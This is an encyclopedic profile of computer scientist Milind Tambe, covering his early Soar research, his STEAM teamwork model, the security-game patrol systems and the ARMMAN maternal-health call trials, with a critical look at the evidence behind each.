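# Milind Tambe: career, research and public views

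## What are Tambe's posts and honours, and where did his research begin?

Milind Tambe holds the Gordon McKay chair of computer science at Harvard University and directs "AI for Social Good" at Google DeepMind. He studies multi-agent systems, which he applied to simulated helicopter pilots in the 1990s and has since applied to security patrols, wildlife parks and public health.

In AI, an agent is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions toward a goal. A multi-agent system contains several agents, sometimes with people among them, whose choices affect one another. Tambe uses the term "AI for social good" for AI research done with non-profits and public agencies on problems such as health, safety and conservation. "Using artificial intelligence to address global challenges is the entire focus of my lab," he said in *Milind Tambe honored by international AI society* (2023),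 an announcement from Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). His early research, which did not have this aim, began with the speed of rule-based programs.

### Posts

The dates below come from Tambe's own *Vita* (2024).

| Dates | Institution | Degree or post |
|---|---|---|
| July 1982 – June 1986 | Birla Institute of Technology and Science (BITS), Pilani, India | M.Sc. (Tech.) in computer science |
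| August 1986 – May 1991 | Carnegie Mellon University | PhD in computer science, under Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom |
| July 1991 – August 1993 | Carnegie Mellon University | Research associate |
| September 1993 – May 2003 | Information Sciences Institute, University of Southern California (USC) | Computer scientist; project leader from May 1998 |
| February 1994 – March 2000 | USC | Research assistant professor |
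| March 2000 – September 2001 | USC | Research associate professor |
| September 2001 – September 2006 | USC | Associate professor |
| October 2006 – August 2019 | USC | Professor of computer science; from March 2010 also of industrial and systems engineering |
| August 2012 – August 2019 | USC | Helen N. and Emmett H. Jones Professor in Engineering |
| August 2016 – August 2019 | USC Center for AI in Society | Founding co-director |
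| August 2019 – | Harvard University | Gordon McKay Professor; director of the Center for Research on Computation and Society |
| September 2019 – | Google | Principal scientist; director of AI for Social Good |

The rows for the 1990s overlap because the Information Sciences Institute is part of USC, and Tambe worked there for almost a decade while he rose through the university's faculty ranks. His earlier *Vita* (2019) adds two directorships of multi-university research projects, one on game theory and human behaviour (2011–16) and one on game theory and cybersecurity (2017–19). It also lists Avata Intelligence, a company he co-founded in January 2013. When he moved to Harvard, he sat on the company's board and, according to Harvard SEAS, directed its research. By March 2024 he no longer included the company among his current positions.

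Tambe's Google title has changed over the years, and biographies disagree about it. University of Waterloo's *AI for Social Impact* (2022), the notice of a lecture he gave that February, places him at "Google Research India", as does Harvard Kennedy School's undated profile, *Milind Tambe*. In March 2024 he himself wrote "Google Research". On 1 May 2025 the host of a talk recorded in World Bank's *AI for Social Impact* (2025) introduced him as principal scientist and director for AI for social good at Google DeepMind, so the name changed between those two dates. Some of his hosts have kept the older wording. The UGA Institute for Artificial Intelligence's *Milind Tambe Delivers 2026 Signature Lecture on AI for Social Good* (2026) still lists him at Google Research, as does a biography that Georgia Tech had online in June 2026. Google is the better authority on its own staff, and on 1 December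 2026 Google Research's profile, *Milind Tambe*, listed him at Google DeepMind, along with his Harvard chair and his directorship of the Harvard centre.

### The thesis: rules that cost too much to use

Tambe's thesis was titled *Eliminating combinatorics from production match*. A production system is a program that stores its knowledge as rules ("productions") of the form "if these conditions hold, do this", and keeps current facts in a working memory. Before acting, it must match the rules against those facts by finding, for each rule, every combination of facts that satisfies all the conditions together. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

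His two advisors, Newell and Rosenbloom, had a direct interest in the matter because they had helped build Soar, a production system that they hoped would become capable of general intelligence. Soar learned only by chunking. When the program got stuck, it worked out an answer as a separate subproblem and stored a new rule, called a chunk. The chunk's conditions were the facts that had mattered to the answer, and its action was the answer. When a similar situation arose, Soar could apply the chunk instead of repeating the reasoning.

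That ought to make the program faster. Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, tested this on eight small tasks. Learning cut the number of actions in all eight, by a factor of between 5 and 14, but the total time spent on matching rose in four. The increase was only about 1 percent for the eight-puzzle (the sliding-tile game), but on a magic-square task the program became four times slower after learning just five chunks, because each action took about 25 times as long. These four were the only such cases among several dozen tasks in Soar's history, but they mattered because Soar's builders wanted it to run unsupervised, and nobody could set a limit on how much a bad chunk might slow it down.

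To match a rule, the program goes through its conditions in order and records each partial match as a token. Each token takes about the same time to process, so the number of tokens is a fair measure of matching time. If each condition can be met in *B* ways, given the matches so far, a rule with *D* conditions produces *B* + *B*² + … + *B*^*D* tokens.

Suppose a program has to travel four steps across a very large grid. Each point has four neighbours, and the working memory describes them only as "connected" to it. Soar learns a chunk from one successful trip that amounts to the rule "if the goal is four connections away, take the first step on the path there." To apply the chunk, the matcher has to trace every four-step path from the current point, which takes 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 tokens. Without the chunk, the program needed four tokens per step.

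The remedy, which the thesis work calls the unique-attribute restriction, was to allow each attribute of an object only one value, so that the matcher does not branch. The programmer replaces "connected", which has four values, with "up", "down", "left" and "right", each pointing to a single neighbour. The chunk learned from the same trip now has the conditions up, right, up, right. Each condition has one candidate, so *B* falls to 1 and matching takes four tokens. In general, the work of matching a rule becomes proportional to its number of conditions.

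The restricted chunk is also less useful, since it covers trips of only one shape, while the 340-token chunk covered every destination four steps away. There are 25 such destinations but 256 paths to them, and the unrestricted matcher did unnecessary work by finding every path. Tambe and colleagues calculated that, for a trip of *p* steps, a restricted program must learn (*p* + 1)² chunks to be as general as one unrestricted chunk. For four steps, it needs 25 chunks and 100 tokens, compared with 340 tokens for the unrestricted chunk. For ten steps, their formulas give 1,210 tokens compared with about 1.4 million. The restricted program must learn and store more chunks, but its token count does not grow exponentially with the length of the trip.

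The timings supported this. After learning, the magic-square task took 2.7 seconds with the restriction and 18.7 seconds without it, with five chunks in both cases. The grid task took 3.1 seconds with the restriction and 12.7 without it, but the restricted program needed 142 chunks compared with 17 for the unrestricted one, and the researchers had picked the extra training runs by hand to fill the gaps. The test therefore shows that the restricted rules are quick to use once the program has them, but gives less evidence of how long a program would take to acquire them on its own.

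Faster matching methods help, and better ordering of the conditions alone doubled or tripled the speed per action on the bad tasks. They cannot remove the exponential growth in matching time in general, because the matching problem is NP-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody has found an efficient general method. Discarding the slow rules, or setting a time limit on the match, would have meant building into Soar a fixed mechanism that might act at the wrong moment. The example in the 1990 paper is a time limit that cuts off a rule just when that rule has to control an external device.

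Because the matcher has at most one partial match to remember at each stage, it can set aside the space in advance. With this approach, Tambe, Kalp and Rosenbloom (1992), in *An Efficient Algorithm for Production Systems with Linear-Time Match*, reported a further gain, a more than tenfold speedup over Rete, the standard matching algorithm of the time. They also conceded that unique attributes make it awkward to represent an unordered set, such as the blocks on a table, because the programmer must first impose some structure on it. Tambe and Rosenbloom (1994), in *Investigating Production System Representations for Non-Combinatorial Match*, judged the trade-offs of unique attributes negative enough to look for alternatives.

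### Teamwork: when an agent should tell the others

At the Information Sciences Institute, Tambe worked on simulated helicopter pilots that also ran on Soar, each with its own copy of the program. They flew in a commercial simulator for military training, in which people and hundreds of agents could share one battlefield. In a typical mission, a company of up to eight attack helicopters flew to a holding point, sent one or two scouts ahead, waited for their report, attacked and flew home. The programmers gave the pilots fixed plans for cooperating at particular moments. For example, a scout that had finished scouting would send a message to those waiting behind.

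This worked with two or three pilots, but it broke down repeatedly in larger exercises in 1995 and 1996. Tambe listed the failures in *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (1997). In one run, the scout crashed into a hillside and the rest of the company waited indefinitely for its message. In another, the commander broke off the fight and flew home, leaving its company at the battle position. One pilot destroyed an enemy vehicle with gunfire but did not tell the others, who then planned an unnecessary detour around it. On another occasion, every helicopter ran out of ammunition, but the company failed to conclude that the mission was over.

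In several of these cases, one member had learned something, or something had happened to it, and the others carried on as if nothing had changed. The programmers first tried to fix each failure by adding a special plan. But they could do this only after seeing the failure, new failures kept appearing as the missions grew, and plans written for helicopters were of little use elsewhere. The pilots had no representation of what the team was doing. Each had a list of its own activities, which didn't distinguish what the company did together, such as "carry out the mission", from what a pilot did by itself, such as "hide behind the hill".

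Tambe's answer was a general model of teamwork called STEAM (a Shell for TEAMwork), which he wrote as about 300 Soar rules that contained nothing specific to helicopters. Its core is the joint intentions theory of Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque. According to that theory, a team Θ that has taken on a task holds a joint persistent goal, written JPG(Θ, *p*, *q*), where *p* is the completion of the task and *q* is the condition that keeps it relevant. The members all believe that *p* is not yet true and want it to become true, and they stay committed until they mutually believe that *p* has been achieved or is impossible, or that *q* no longer holds.

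The requirement of mutual belief determines when an agent communicates. A pilot that privately discovers that the task is finished or hopeless may not drop it yet, because its teammates are still committed. It must first bring them to the same belief, usually by sending a message. A commander that breaks off an engagement must therefore inform the company before turning for home, and nobody has to write a special rule for this. STEAM also tracks who is responsible for each part of a team task. If the only scout crashes, the others can recognize that no one is doing the scouting and assign it to another helicopter.

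Agents that followed the theory literally would communicate constantly, which has drawbacks and risks, especially on a battlefield. Tambe therefore added a step in which an agent weighs these against the harm that staying silent might cause. He tested STEAM on the attack helicopters and on a second group of up to sixteen transport and escort helicopters. He chose football for the third test because he wanted something quite different from either.

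RoboCup is an international football tournament for robots and software players, set up to encourage research on multi-agent systems. In its simulation league, every player is a separate program. The USC team, ISIS, finished third out of 29 teams in that league in 1997, the tournament's first year, and was the best American entry. About 35 percent of STEAM's code carried over from the helicopters, and the players used it for all their communication. Midfielders, for instance, warned each other of an approaching attack so that they could defend together.

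The 35 percent reuse of STEAM's code is better evidence than the bronze place for Tambe's argument that a model of teamwork can move from one setting to another, though it also means that roughly two thirds of STEAM was not reused. The football result depended on more than teamwork. The ISIS players had also learned where to kick from recorded examples, and they sometimes lost track of the ball because they were poor at predicting where it would be. A team from Carnegie Mellon also reached the semi-finals, with a different scheme for teamwork. Tambe's students later entered RoboCup's earthquake-rescue competition, where they won a third place and a silver medal in 2001. His group later worked on teams that include people, where an agent must also decide when to leave a decision to a person.

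### Honours

Tambe won his first major prizes for research on teamwork. In 2005 he received the Autonomous Agents Research Award from SIGART, the artificial intelligence group of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), for "seminal contributions" to the theory, applications and software of teamwork. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) made him a fellow in 2007, citing "pioneering applications in teamwork systems". *Towards Flexible Teamwork* won a 2012 award from the International Foundation for Autonomous Agents and Multiagent Systems (IFAAMAS) for influential papers at least ten years old. The ACM elected him a fellow in 2013, citing "multi-agent systems, teamwork and security games". Security games are the mathematical models behind the patrol schedules that his group had built by 2013 for airports, air marshals and the Coast Guard.

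The patrol work had already won prizes outside computer science. The Christopher Columbus Fellowship Foundation, a US federal agency, gave Tambe its Homeland Security Award in 2010. In 2011 the work won the Military Operations Research Society's Rist Prize, which recognises the practical benefits of operations research, the mathematical study of how to use limited resources. In 2012 a paper on the Coast Guard's patrols won the Daniel H. Wagner Prize of INFORMS, the professional society for that field. The 2024 *Vita* also lists commendations from users, including the Los Angeles airport police (2009), the Federal Air Marshals Service (2011) and the Commandant of the Coast Guard (2013). These commendations are good evidence that the agencies used the software and were content with it, but they do not measure whether the patrols stopped anyone.

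From 2018 the award texts turn to social good:

- The John McCarthy Award of the International Joint Conference on AI (2018), for established mid-career researchers, recognised "important practical applications of AI and multi-agent systems for social good".
- The AAAI's Robert S. Engelmore Memorial Lecture Award (2019) mentioned the application of his multi-agent research to "problems of societal significance".
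- The AAAI's Feigenbaum Prize (2023), which the association gives every two years for research by experimental methods, named his work in "security, healthcare, and conservation".
- The AAAI Award for Artificial Intelligence for the Benefit of Humanity (2024) went to him, according to Harvard SEAS's *Tambe receives AAAI Award for AI for the Benefit of Humanity*, for applications "benefiting humanity on an international scale".

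The 2024 award is his latest known major award, and his Google Research profile listed nothing newer in December 2026. His old institute in Pilani named him a distinguished alumnus in 2020, and USC gave him a teaching and mentoring award in 2010. Three of his doctoral students have won the IFAAMAS dissertation award, now named after Victor Lesser: Manish Jain in 2013, Bryan Wilder in 2022 and Tonghan Wang, whom he supervised with David Parkes. Wang won the 2025 award, which IFAAMAS's *Awards* (2026) records as part of the foundation's 2026 conference.

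## What did he build at the University of Southern California?

In the mid-2000s, Tambe's group at USC began studying how a patrol can keep an opponent who is watching it from predicting where it will go next. His work in the 1990s had dealt with the opposite problem, in which helicopter pilots and football players had to keep their teammates informed. For the patrol problem, the group developed the security game, a model in which a defender spreads limited patrols over targets and an attacker who has watched the patrols picks a target.

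### How a security game works

Police at a large airport cannot guard every terminal all day. Anyone who watches for a few weeks will learn a fixed schedule, and people who try to make up a random one tend to fall into patterns. Rolling dice avoids the patterns but protects a quiet terminal as much as a crowded one.

Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues (2012), in *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning*, treat patrol planning as a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a plan and the other sees it before responding. The defender commits to a mixed strategy, a plan that chooses among actions at random with set probabilities. The attacker learns the probabilities by watching, but not where the patrol will be on a particular day, and strikes the target with the highest expected gain. The software looks for the probabilities that leave the defender best off given that response, then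 uses them to draw each day's schedule at random.

Suppose one patrol has to cover two terminals. Terminal A is worth 3 to the attacker and terminal B is worth 1, and an attack on a guarded terminal gains nothing. If the patrol always guards A, the attacker goes to B and gets 1. If it splits its time evenly, A is open half the time and the attacker expects 1.5 there, so an even split is worse for the patrol than always guarding A. If the patrol guards A with probability *p*, the attacker expects 3(1 − *p*) at A and *p* at B, and attacks the terminal where the amount is larger. As *p* rises, the first amount falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal. That happens at *p* = 3/4, where the attacker expects 0.75 at either terminal.

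Three-quarters is also A's share of the total value, but guarding in proportion to value stops being the best plan once there are more targets. With a third terminal that is also worth 1, proportional guarding gives A 60 percent of the patrol's time and lets the attacker expect 1.2 by attacking A. The best plan gives A five-sevenths of the time and the others one-seventh each, so the attacker expects about 0.86 wherever he goes.

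The models that agencies used have four payoffs for each target, because the two sides may value the same event differently. In one example from Ordóñez and colleagues, an attack on a guarded target gives the defender 5 and the attacker −10, while an attack on an unguarded target gives the defender −20 and the attacker 30. The police also do not know whom they face, so the model can include several types of attacker, such as a well-funded group and a lone amateur, each with its own payoffs and probability.

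Real schedules are hard to compute because there are so many possible ones. In *Milind Tambe on game theory in security applications*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI), Tambe gives the example of assigning 20 air marshals to 1,000 flights. This can be done in about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ ways, far too many for a computer to list. The group noticed that the damage from an attack depends only on whether the attacked flight has a marshal, not on where the other marshals are, so the program can work with 1,000 numbers, the probability of cover for each flight.

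Those numbers still have to correspond to trips that a marshal can make. If a single marshal can fly either flights 1 and 2 or flights 2 and 3, no schedule can cover flights 1 and 3 half the time each and leave flight 2 uncovered, because both trips include flight 2. The program has to satisfy thousands of restrictions like this while it searches for the best probabilities.

### Airports, flights, harbours and trains

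| System | User | What it scheduled | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARMOR | Los Angeles airport police | Road checkpoints and dog patrols | August 2007 – August 2017 |
| IRIS | Federal Air Marshals Service | Marshals on some international flights | From October 2009 |
| PROTECT | US Coast Guard | Boat patrols in ports and around ferries | April 2011 – December 2017 |
| TRUSTS | Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department | Fare checks on the metro | Trials, January 2012 – May 2013 |

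Tambe gives these dates in his 2024 *Vita*. Taylor, Kiekintveld and colleagues write in *A Framework for Evaluating Deployed Security Systems* (2010) that before ARMOR, the airport police set up one checkpoint a day, left it there all day and moved it from road to road in a fixed, repeating order. Anyone who noted the order could tell which roads would have no checkpoint the next day. ARMOR moved the checkpoints during the day and planned the rounds of bomb-sniffing dogs in the eight terminals. Officers could override it but had not done so by 2010. They had been less happy with an early version that planned the dog patrols in minute detail, and the group replaced it with a looser schedule.

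IRIS required someone to specify how much each flight mattered. A test on one week's data had 2,571 flights with four payoffs each, or 10,284 numbers. The group instead asked officials to rate features that many flights share, which took 114 numbers regardless of how many flights there were.

PROTECT began in Boston, which the Coast Guard chose partly for its relatively simple geography, according to Defense Media Network. The first version sent boats from one target to the next, and the crews felt micromanaged. An, Shieh and colleagues (2012) describe in *PROTECT* how the researchers then grouped nearby targets into patrol areas, nine of them in the Boston model. Another complaint was that none of 60 patrols had started at 4 a.m. or 4 p.m. Such gaps are expected in a random schedule, since a program that picks each starting hour evenly from 24 will miss about two of them on average in 60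 draws. The researchers had to write the Coast Guard a layman's briefing on randomness. The Coast Guard later took PROTECT to New York and to Los Angeles and Long Beach.

The Los Angeles metro had no gates or turnstiles when the group began work there, so it depended on officers who checked tickets. The early schedules listed which trains the officers should board and when, but an officer who stopped to write a citation missed the next train, which made the rest of the schedule useless. In *Game-Theoretic Security Patrolling with Dynamic Execution Uncertainty*, Delle Fave, Jiang and colleagues replaced the fixed list with a plan that covers every station and time, so that a delayed officer could get a new schedule on a smartphone from wherever he was. In their simulations with a 5 percent chance of a ten-minute delay, teams that gave up their schedule at the first interruption brought in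 only 73.5 percent of the revenue of teams with the new plan.

Tambe doesn't say why ARMOR or PROTECT ended, and no explanation from the airport police or the Coast Guard has surfaced. The *Vita* entry that gives December 2017 as PROTECT's end date also describes it as "currently deployed", evidently in wording left over from an earlier version. Agencies drop software for many reasons, including budgets and changes of staff, so the end dates are weak evidence that anything was wrong. But in 2014 Tambe took several years of continued use as a sign that the agencies found the software valuable, and by that reasoning the decision to stop needs explaining too.

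Tambe's company Avata Intelligence, which started in 2013 as Armorway, grew out of this research. It took over development of the metro software. Procore Technologies, which makes construction-management software, acquired the company in 2020.

### Did the patrols make anyone safer?

Luke Muehlhauser, who conducted the 2014 interview, asked for evidence that these systems had improved security over earlier methods. Tambe conceded that his group could run thousands of careful simulations but not controlled experiments with the deployed systems, and that nobody can prove a place is completely secure. He offered evidence for the narrower claim that the software does better than schedules made by people or by rolling dice.

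Some of the evidence for ARMOR comes from tests against simulated attackers, including one that learns patterns from past schedules. In the group's model of the Los Angeles terminals, three dogs on ARMOR's schedule protected the airport better than six dogs assigned evenly at random. With equal numbers of dogs, no schedule could do better than ARMOR's in this kind of comparison, because ARMOR selects the schedule that scores best in the same model. The size of the gap is informative for the police only if the real attacker and payoffs resemble those in the model.

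In experiments, paid volunteers played the attacker in a game where pirates guarded treasure. The volunteers earned more if they robbed an unguarded spot. The researchers varied the payoffs and how much of the pirates' strategy the players could see, from nothing to everything. ARMOR's schedules beat uniform randomization in every condition, often by a large margin. The result does not depend on attackers being perfectly rational, but as Taylor and colleagues acknowledged, laboratory volunteers are not drawn from the same population as terrorists.

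In Boston, the Coast Guard compared its patrols before and after PROTECT. Before, patrols had a busy day and a slack day each week, and crews visited important areas often on some days and seldom on others. Both patterns largely disappeared afterwards. The Coast Guard also had a team study the port as a terrorist group might. The team judged that deterrence had improved, though An and colleagues give no figures. Crews filed no reports of illicit activity before PROTECT but filed some afterwards, with no more boats or money. However, the team had also given crews better guidance on how to patrol. An and colleagues credit the improvement to both PROTECT and this guidance, and the data cannot separate their effects.

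Tambe's group had human schedulers and the software each plan one day's patrols for 90 officers on the Los Angeles metro. The human schedulers needed almost a day to produce their plans. Outside evaluators, who didn't know which plans were the software's, rated the software's plans higher by a statistically significant margin. This is good evidence that the software saves labour and that its plans look sound to professionals, though the evaluators judged them only on paper.

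The fare-evasion trial is the strongest item on Tambe's list because it involved real offenders. On 21 weekdays in July and August 2013, two officers at a time checked tickets on the metro's Blue Line for up to two hours. They followed game-theoretic schedules on 11 days (855 minutes in all) and random schedules on the other 10 (765 minutes), without knowing which kind they had. They could leave a schedule that seemed unproductive and restart from a place they thought better, which they did eight times with the random schedules and never with the game-theoretic ones. Tambe reported that officers caught significantly more fare evaders when they followed the game-theoretic schedules.

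Delle Fave and colleagues already knew from simulations that the random schedules performed badly, but used them for comparison because most agencies that automate their patrols use something similar. The trial did not test schedules made by people. Riders also did not have time in 21 days to learn the patrols' habits and adjust to them, as the attacker in a security game is assumed to do. The trial therefore shows that the software sent officers to places where people were evading fares, but not whether fewer people would evade them once the patrols became familiar.

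The evidence is even weaker for terrorism. In January 2009, police found firearms in seven stops at ARMOR's checkpoints, including 22 in a single stop, and the stops led to five arrests. Taylor and colleagues called these figures encouraging but "not conclusive". They had no count of the weapons that got through, and the airport had meanwhile received a larger security budget and begun to run several checkpoints at once. Arrest statistics that might have allowed a proper comparison were too sensitive for the police to release. The researchers could in principle have switched ARMOR on and off on different days, but they thought this impractical at best and unethical at worst. Patrols may also work by deterring attacks, which researchers can't count because they never happen.

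### What the model assumes

The published criticism of these models comes mostly from Tambe and his collaborators. The payoffs, for instance, are experts' estimates, and Taylor and colleagues warned that arbitrary changes in them can produce arbitrary changes in the schedule. In one check, they quadrupled the defender's loss from every successful attack. The plans for one and three checkpoints stayed the same and the plan for two changed slightly, which is reassuring about that one kind of error.

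A larger worry was the assumption that attackers are perfectly rational. PROTECT replaced it with a "quantal response" model, in which an attacker usually prefers better targets but sometimes picks a worse one. The chance that he picks a target is proportional to *e* raised to the power *λU*, where *U* is his expected gain there and *λ* measures how consistently he chooses well. At *λ* = 0 he picks at random, and at very high values he always takes the best target. The group set *λ* to 1.5 for Boston. In the airport example above, with the patrol split evenly, such an attacker would go to terminal A about 82 percent of the time instead of always. In simulations, patrols planned this way did better against a range of plausible attackers than patrols planned for a perfectly rational one, and they lost less when crews did not follow the plan exactly.

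Some offenders take a chance when they see one, without spending weeks learning a patrol's probabilities. Ordóñez and colleagues had applied the standard game to street crime in a busy district of Santiago, Chile, using two years of police reports to pick 119 places to patrol and to sort offenders into nine types. The approach did well by the model's own measure. But in *Defending Against Opportunistic Criminals* (2014), Zhang, Jiang, Tambe and colleagues called the standard game "ill-suited" to opportunistic crime because it assumes a highly strategic and resourceful opponent.

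### From terrorists to poachers

By 2014 Tambe was also working on poaching and illegal fishing. The Coast Guard's research centre had given his group about $185,000 the year before to adapt the security game to fisheries. These crimes are easier to study than terrorism because they happen often and leave traces. His group had almost no attacks from which to learn how terrorists choose targets, but it had data on where poachers went and what they did, and could fit its model of the attacker to that data.

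This work led to PAWS, the Protection Assistant for Wildlife Security, which combines a model of poachers' behaviour with a security game to produce routes for rangers. PAWS accounts for terrain, which matters more here than at an airport because a route that looks short on a map may be impossible to walk. Tambe says tests began in 2014, in Uganda and southeast Asia. He also planned to build PAWS into SMART, software that conservation agencies already used, with the aim of reaching more than 600 national parks.

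When Tambe moved to Harvard in 2019, Harvard SEAS reported that non-governmental organisations and state governments were using PAWS at wildlife preserves around the world. To judge whether it protects animals, one would need to compare what rangers found on its routes with what they found on their usual ones, and check whether poaching fell or just moved elsewhere.

### The USC Center for AI in Society

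Tambe founded the USC Center for AI in Society with Eric Rice, a professor in the university's school of social work. It opened on 5 October 2016 with four researchers from engineering and three from social work, and its subjects ranged from climate change to homelessness. *AI For A Better Tomorrow* (Tillmann, 2016) called it one of the first university centres devoted to AI as a force for good. Tambe's *Vita* lists about $750,000 in funding for the centre's first three years and gifts for particular projects, such as $200,000 from Microsoft for conservation.

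He and Rice had already begun working with social workers from Safe Place for Youth on HIV among homeless young people in Los Angeles. Social workers can train only a few young people as peer leaders, who then encourage their friends to take an HIV test, so it matters whom they choose. The most popular candidates are not always the best group, because they may all know the same people. Choosing a small group that will together reach as many others as possible is a problem computer scientists call influence maximization. It is harder when nobody has a full map of who knows whom, as is usual among homeless people. The researchers' algorithm therefore used what the social workers learned about friendships during the programme to improve its next choices.

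Tambe said at the opening that preliminary results were positive, but Tillmann gives no numbers. The group later ran a large clinical trial of the method, which Tambe's student Bryan Wilder presented at a workshop in 2020.

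## What has he done at Harvard and Google, and has it worked?

Tambe directs Harvard's Center for Research on Computation and Society, which prioritises public health and wildlife conservation, according to a 2022 profile by the university's Mittal Institute. In October 2022 the centre hosted a workshop on how AI could help conservation managers with decisions such as where to send rangers and which land to protect. At Google he started AI for Social Good, a programme that pairs AI researchers with non-profits. It matched six projects in 2020 and 30 in 2021.

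One of the non-profits was ARMMAN, in Mumbai, which works to reduce death and illness among mothers and infants in India. Its phone service mMitra, which began in 2013, sent pregnant women and new mothers a weekly recorded health message of one or two minutes, timed to the stage of pregnancy or the baby's age. About 90 percent of the women lived below the World Bank's international poverty line. Roughly 22 percent dropped out within three months. A live call from a health worker could fix a phone problem, answer questions or encourage a woman to keep listening, but ARMMAN had far too few staff to call everyone who stopped.

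### Whom should a health worker phone?

Tambe's group had dealt with a similar shortage at the airport, where the police had too few patrols to cover all the terminals. Mothers, unlike attackers, don't study the schedule and work around it, but their listening habits change. A woman who listens this week may stop next week, and one who has stopped may start again on her own. The group therefore used a model called a restless multi-armed bandit, or restless bandit. The name comes from slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). A gambler can play only a few machines at a time, and these machines are "restless" because they change even when nobody is playing them.

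Verma, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026), in *Decisions and Deployment*, set out the model in a retrospective that Tambe co-wrote. Each week a mother is in one of two states. She is "engaging" if she listened to at least one message for more than 30 seconds, and "not engaging" otherwise. The health workers either phone her or leave her alone. Four probabilities describe her: the chance that she will be engaging next week, from each of the two states, with and without a call. Every engaging week earns one point, and the aim is to collect as many points as possible over a long period, with later weeks counting for less. If *aᵢ* is 1 when mother *i* gets a call and 0 when she doesn't, the weekly limit for *N* mothers is

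*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*_*N* ≤ *K*

The *K* calls should go to the women whose chance of listening will rise most if they are phoned, who may not be the women most likely to drop out. For example, suppose a health worker has time to phone only one of two mothers, neither of whom listened this week. For simplicity, this example counts only next week's listening. Mother A has a 10 percent chance of listening next week without a call and a 15 percent chance with one. For mother B the chances are 50 and 80 percent. Phoning B adds 0.30 to the expected number of listeners and phoning A adds only 0.05, so the health worker should phone B, even though A is much more likely to drop out.

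The Whittle index, which the mathematician Peter Whittle proposed in 1988, turns this comparison into a score for each mother. It is based on a hypothetical bonus that the planner earns for every mother it does not phone. A mother's index is the smallest bonus at which not phoning her is as good as phoning her. In the one-week version, the index is the gain from the call, 0.05 for A and 0.30 for B.

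The real index also counts later weeks, which can narrow the gap. Suppose that either mother, after a week of listening, has a 90 percent chance of listening the next week, and that neither gets a second call. If A listens one week, her chance of listening the next is 90 percent instead of 10, so 80 percent of the gain carries over each week. One call to her adds 0.05 + 0.04 + 0.032 + …, or 0.25 weeks of listening in total. B often starts again by herself, so only 40 percent of her gain carries over each week, and the total is 0.5 weeks. B still comes first, but the gain from calling her is now twice A's instead of six times.

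Each week the program ranks the mothers by index, and health workers phone the top *K*. The ranking is a shortcut, used because computing the best plan exactly is impractical for thousands of women. A paper that Google Research lists among Tambe's publications shows that Whittle index rankings can fail in simple, realistic cases.

A mother's four probabilities aren't known in advance, so a neural network estimates them from what she told ARMMAN when she enrolled, such as her age, education, income and language. The network is trained on the listening records of earlier participants. In the group's first method, it learned to predict the probabilities as accurately as it could, and a separate step then computed the indices. But some errors matter more than others, because only some change who gets a call. If the network puts B's gain at 0.20 instead of 0.30, B still ranks above A and the health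 worker makes the same call. A much smaller error about two mothers on either side of the cut-off can send the call to the wrong one.

Decision-focused learning instead trains the network on the quality of the choice. The program predicts the probabilities, computes the indices and estimates from past records how much listening the resulting calls would have produced. It then adjusts the network to raise that estimate. This requires calculating how a small change in the network alters the estimate, so the group built versions of the index and the ranking that vary smoothly.

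### Did the calls keep women listening?

The first trial ran for seven weeks with 23,003 women in three groups. In the first group, health workers phoned the women the two-stage restless bandit picked. In the second they phoned women in rotation, and in the third they phoned nobody. The researchers counted engagement drops. For each week, they added one for every woman who had been listening at the start but no longer was, and subtracted one for every woman who had started listening since.

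The restless bandit group had 32 percent fewer drops than the group without calls (*p* = 0.044, which means that if the calls did nothing, chance would produce a gap this large about 4 percent of the time). Calling in rotation cut drops by only 5 percent, which is well within the range of chance. The restless bandit and rotation groups both received calls, so comparing them isolates the effect of the algorithm. The restless bandit group had 28 percent fewer drops than the rotation group (*p* = 0.098). Verma and colleagues count this as significant at a threshold of 0.1, but the usual threshold is 0.05, so the evidence that the choice of women mattered is only suggestive.

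The second trial split 9,000 women evenly among decision-focused learning, the two-stage method and no calls. For six weeks, each method picked 300 women a week to call. The group without calls had 1,765 drops. Compared with that group, decision-focused learning prevented about 560 drops, or 31 percent, and the two-stage method prevented 181, or 10 percent. Decision-focused learning gained one week of listening for about every three women on its call list, versus one for every ten with the two-stage method.

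The difference is large and favours the newer method, but the retrospective gives no *p*-value for it. The two-stage method's effect was 32 percent in the first trial, three times its effect in the later one, so the 31 percent for decision-focused learning may not be stable either.

Google's public account makes the results sound stronger. Tambe and Aparna Taneja, who leads Google DeepMind's research on maternal health, write in *Making every call count* that the model identified the women most at risk of leaving and that about 30 percent of those at highest risk stayed as a result. The trials instead measured the reduction in weekly drops across a whole group. The model was also designed to find the women a call would help most, and these women, like mother B, may not be those at highest risk.

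### Did their health habits change?

Listening to messages is only useful if it changes how women care for themselves and their babies. In *Beyond Listenership*, Dasgupta, Gharat and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does, with 34,453 women who had enrolled in three monthly cohorts. They randomly split each cohort in half and used decision-focused learning to pick women in both halves, but health workers phoned only those picked in one half. Those picked in the other half were the comparison group. Listening rose by 3.6 percent among the women who got calls and fell by 8.5 percent in the comparison group.

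Interviewers then phoned 3,024 of the women without knowing which group each was in. Someone answered in 2,555 cases, and 1,554 women completed the interview. The table gives the three results the researchers present as significant and one they do not discuss. A score of 0.25 means a quarter of the women gave the answer counted as correct.

| Question | Without call | With call | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
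| Are you taking iron tablets after delivery? | 0.234 | 0.283 | 0.098 |
| Are you taking calcium tablets after delivery? | 0.244 | 0.306 | 0.041 |
| What was the baby's weight at birth? | 0.766 | 0.836 | 0.008 |
| Should the baby be fed at night? | 0.982 | 0.962 | 0.103 |

The iron result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance, although both the 2025 paper and the retrospective call it significant. A *p*-value near 0.1 is weak evidence. By almost the same standard, the last row would show that the calls made women slightly less likely to know that a baby needs feeding at night, which is implausible.

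The number of questions also weakens the other two results. Dasgupta and colleagues mention 23 questions in their text and list 22 in their tables. If the calls had no effect and the 22 questions were independent, there would be about a 30 percent chance that two or more had *p* below 0.05. A strict correction for 22 tests would require *p* below about 0.002, and none of the results meets that threshold.

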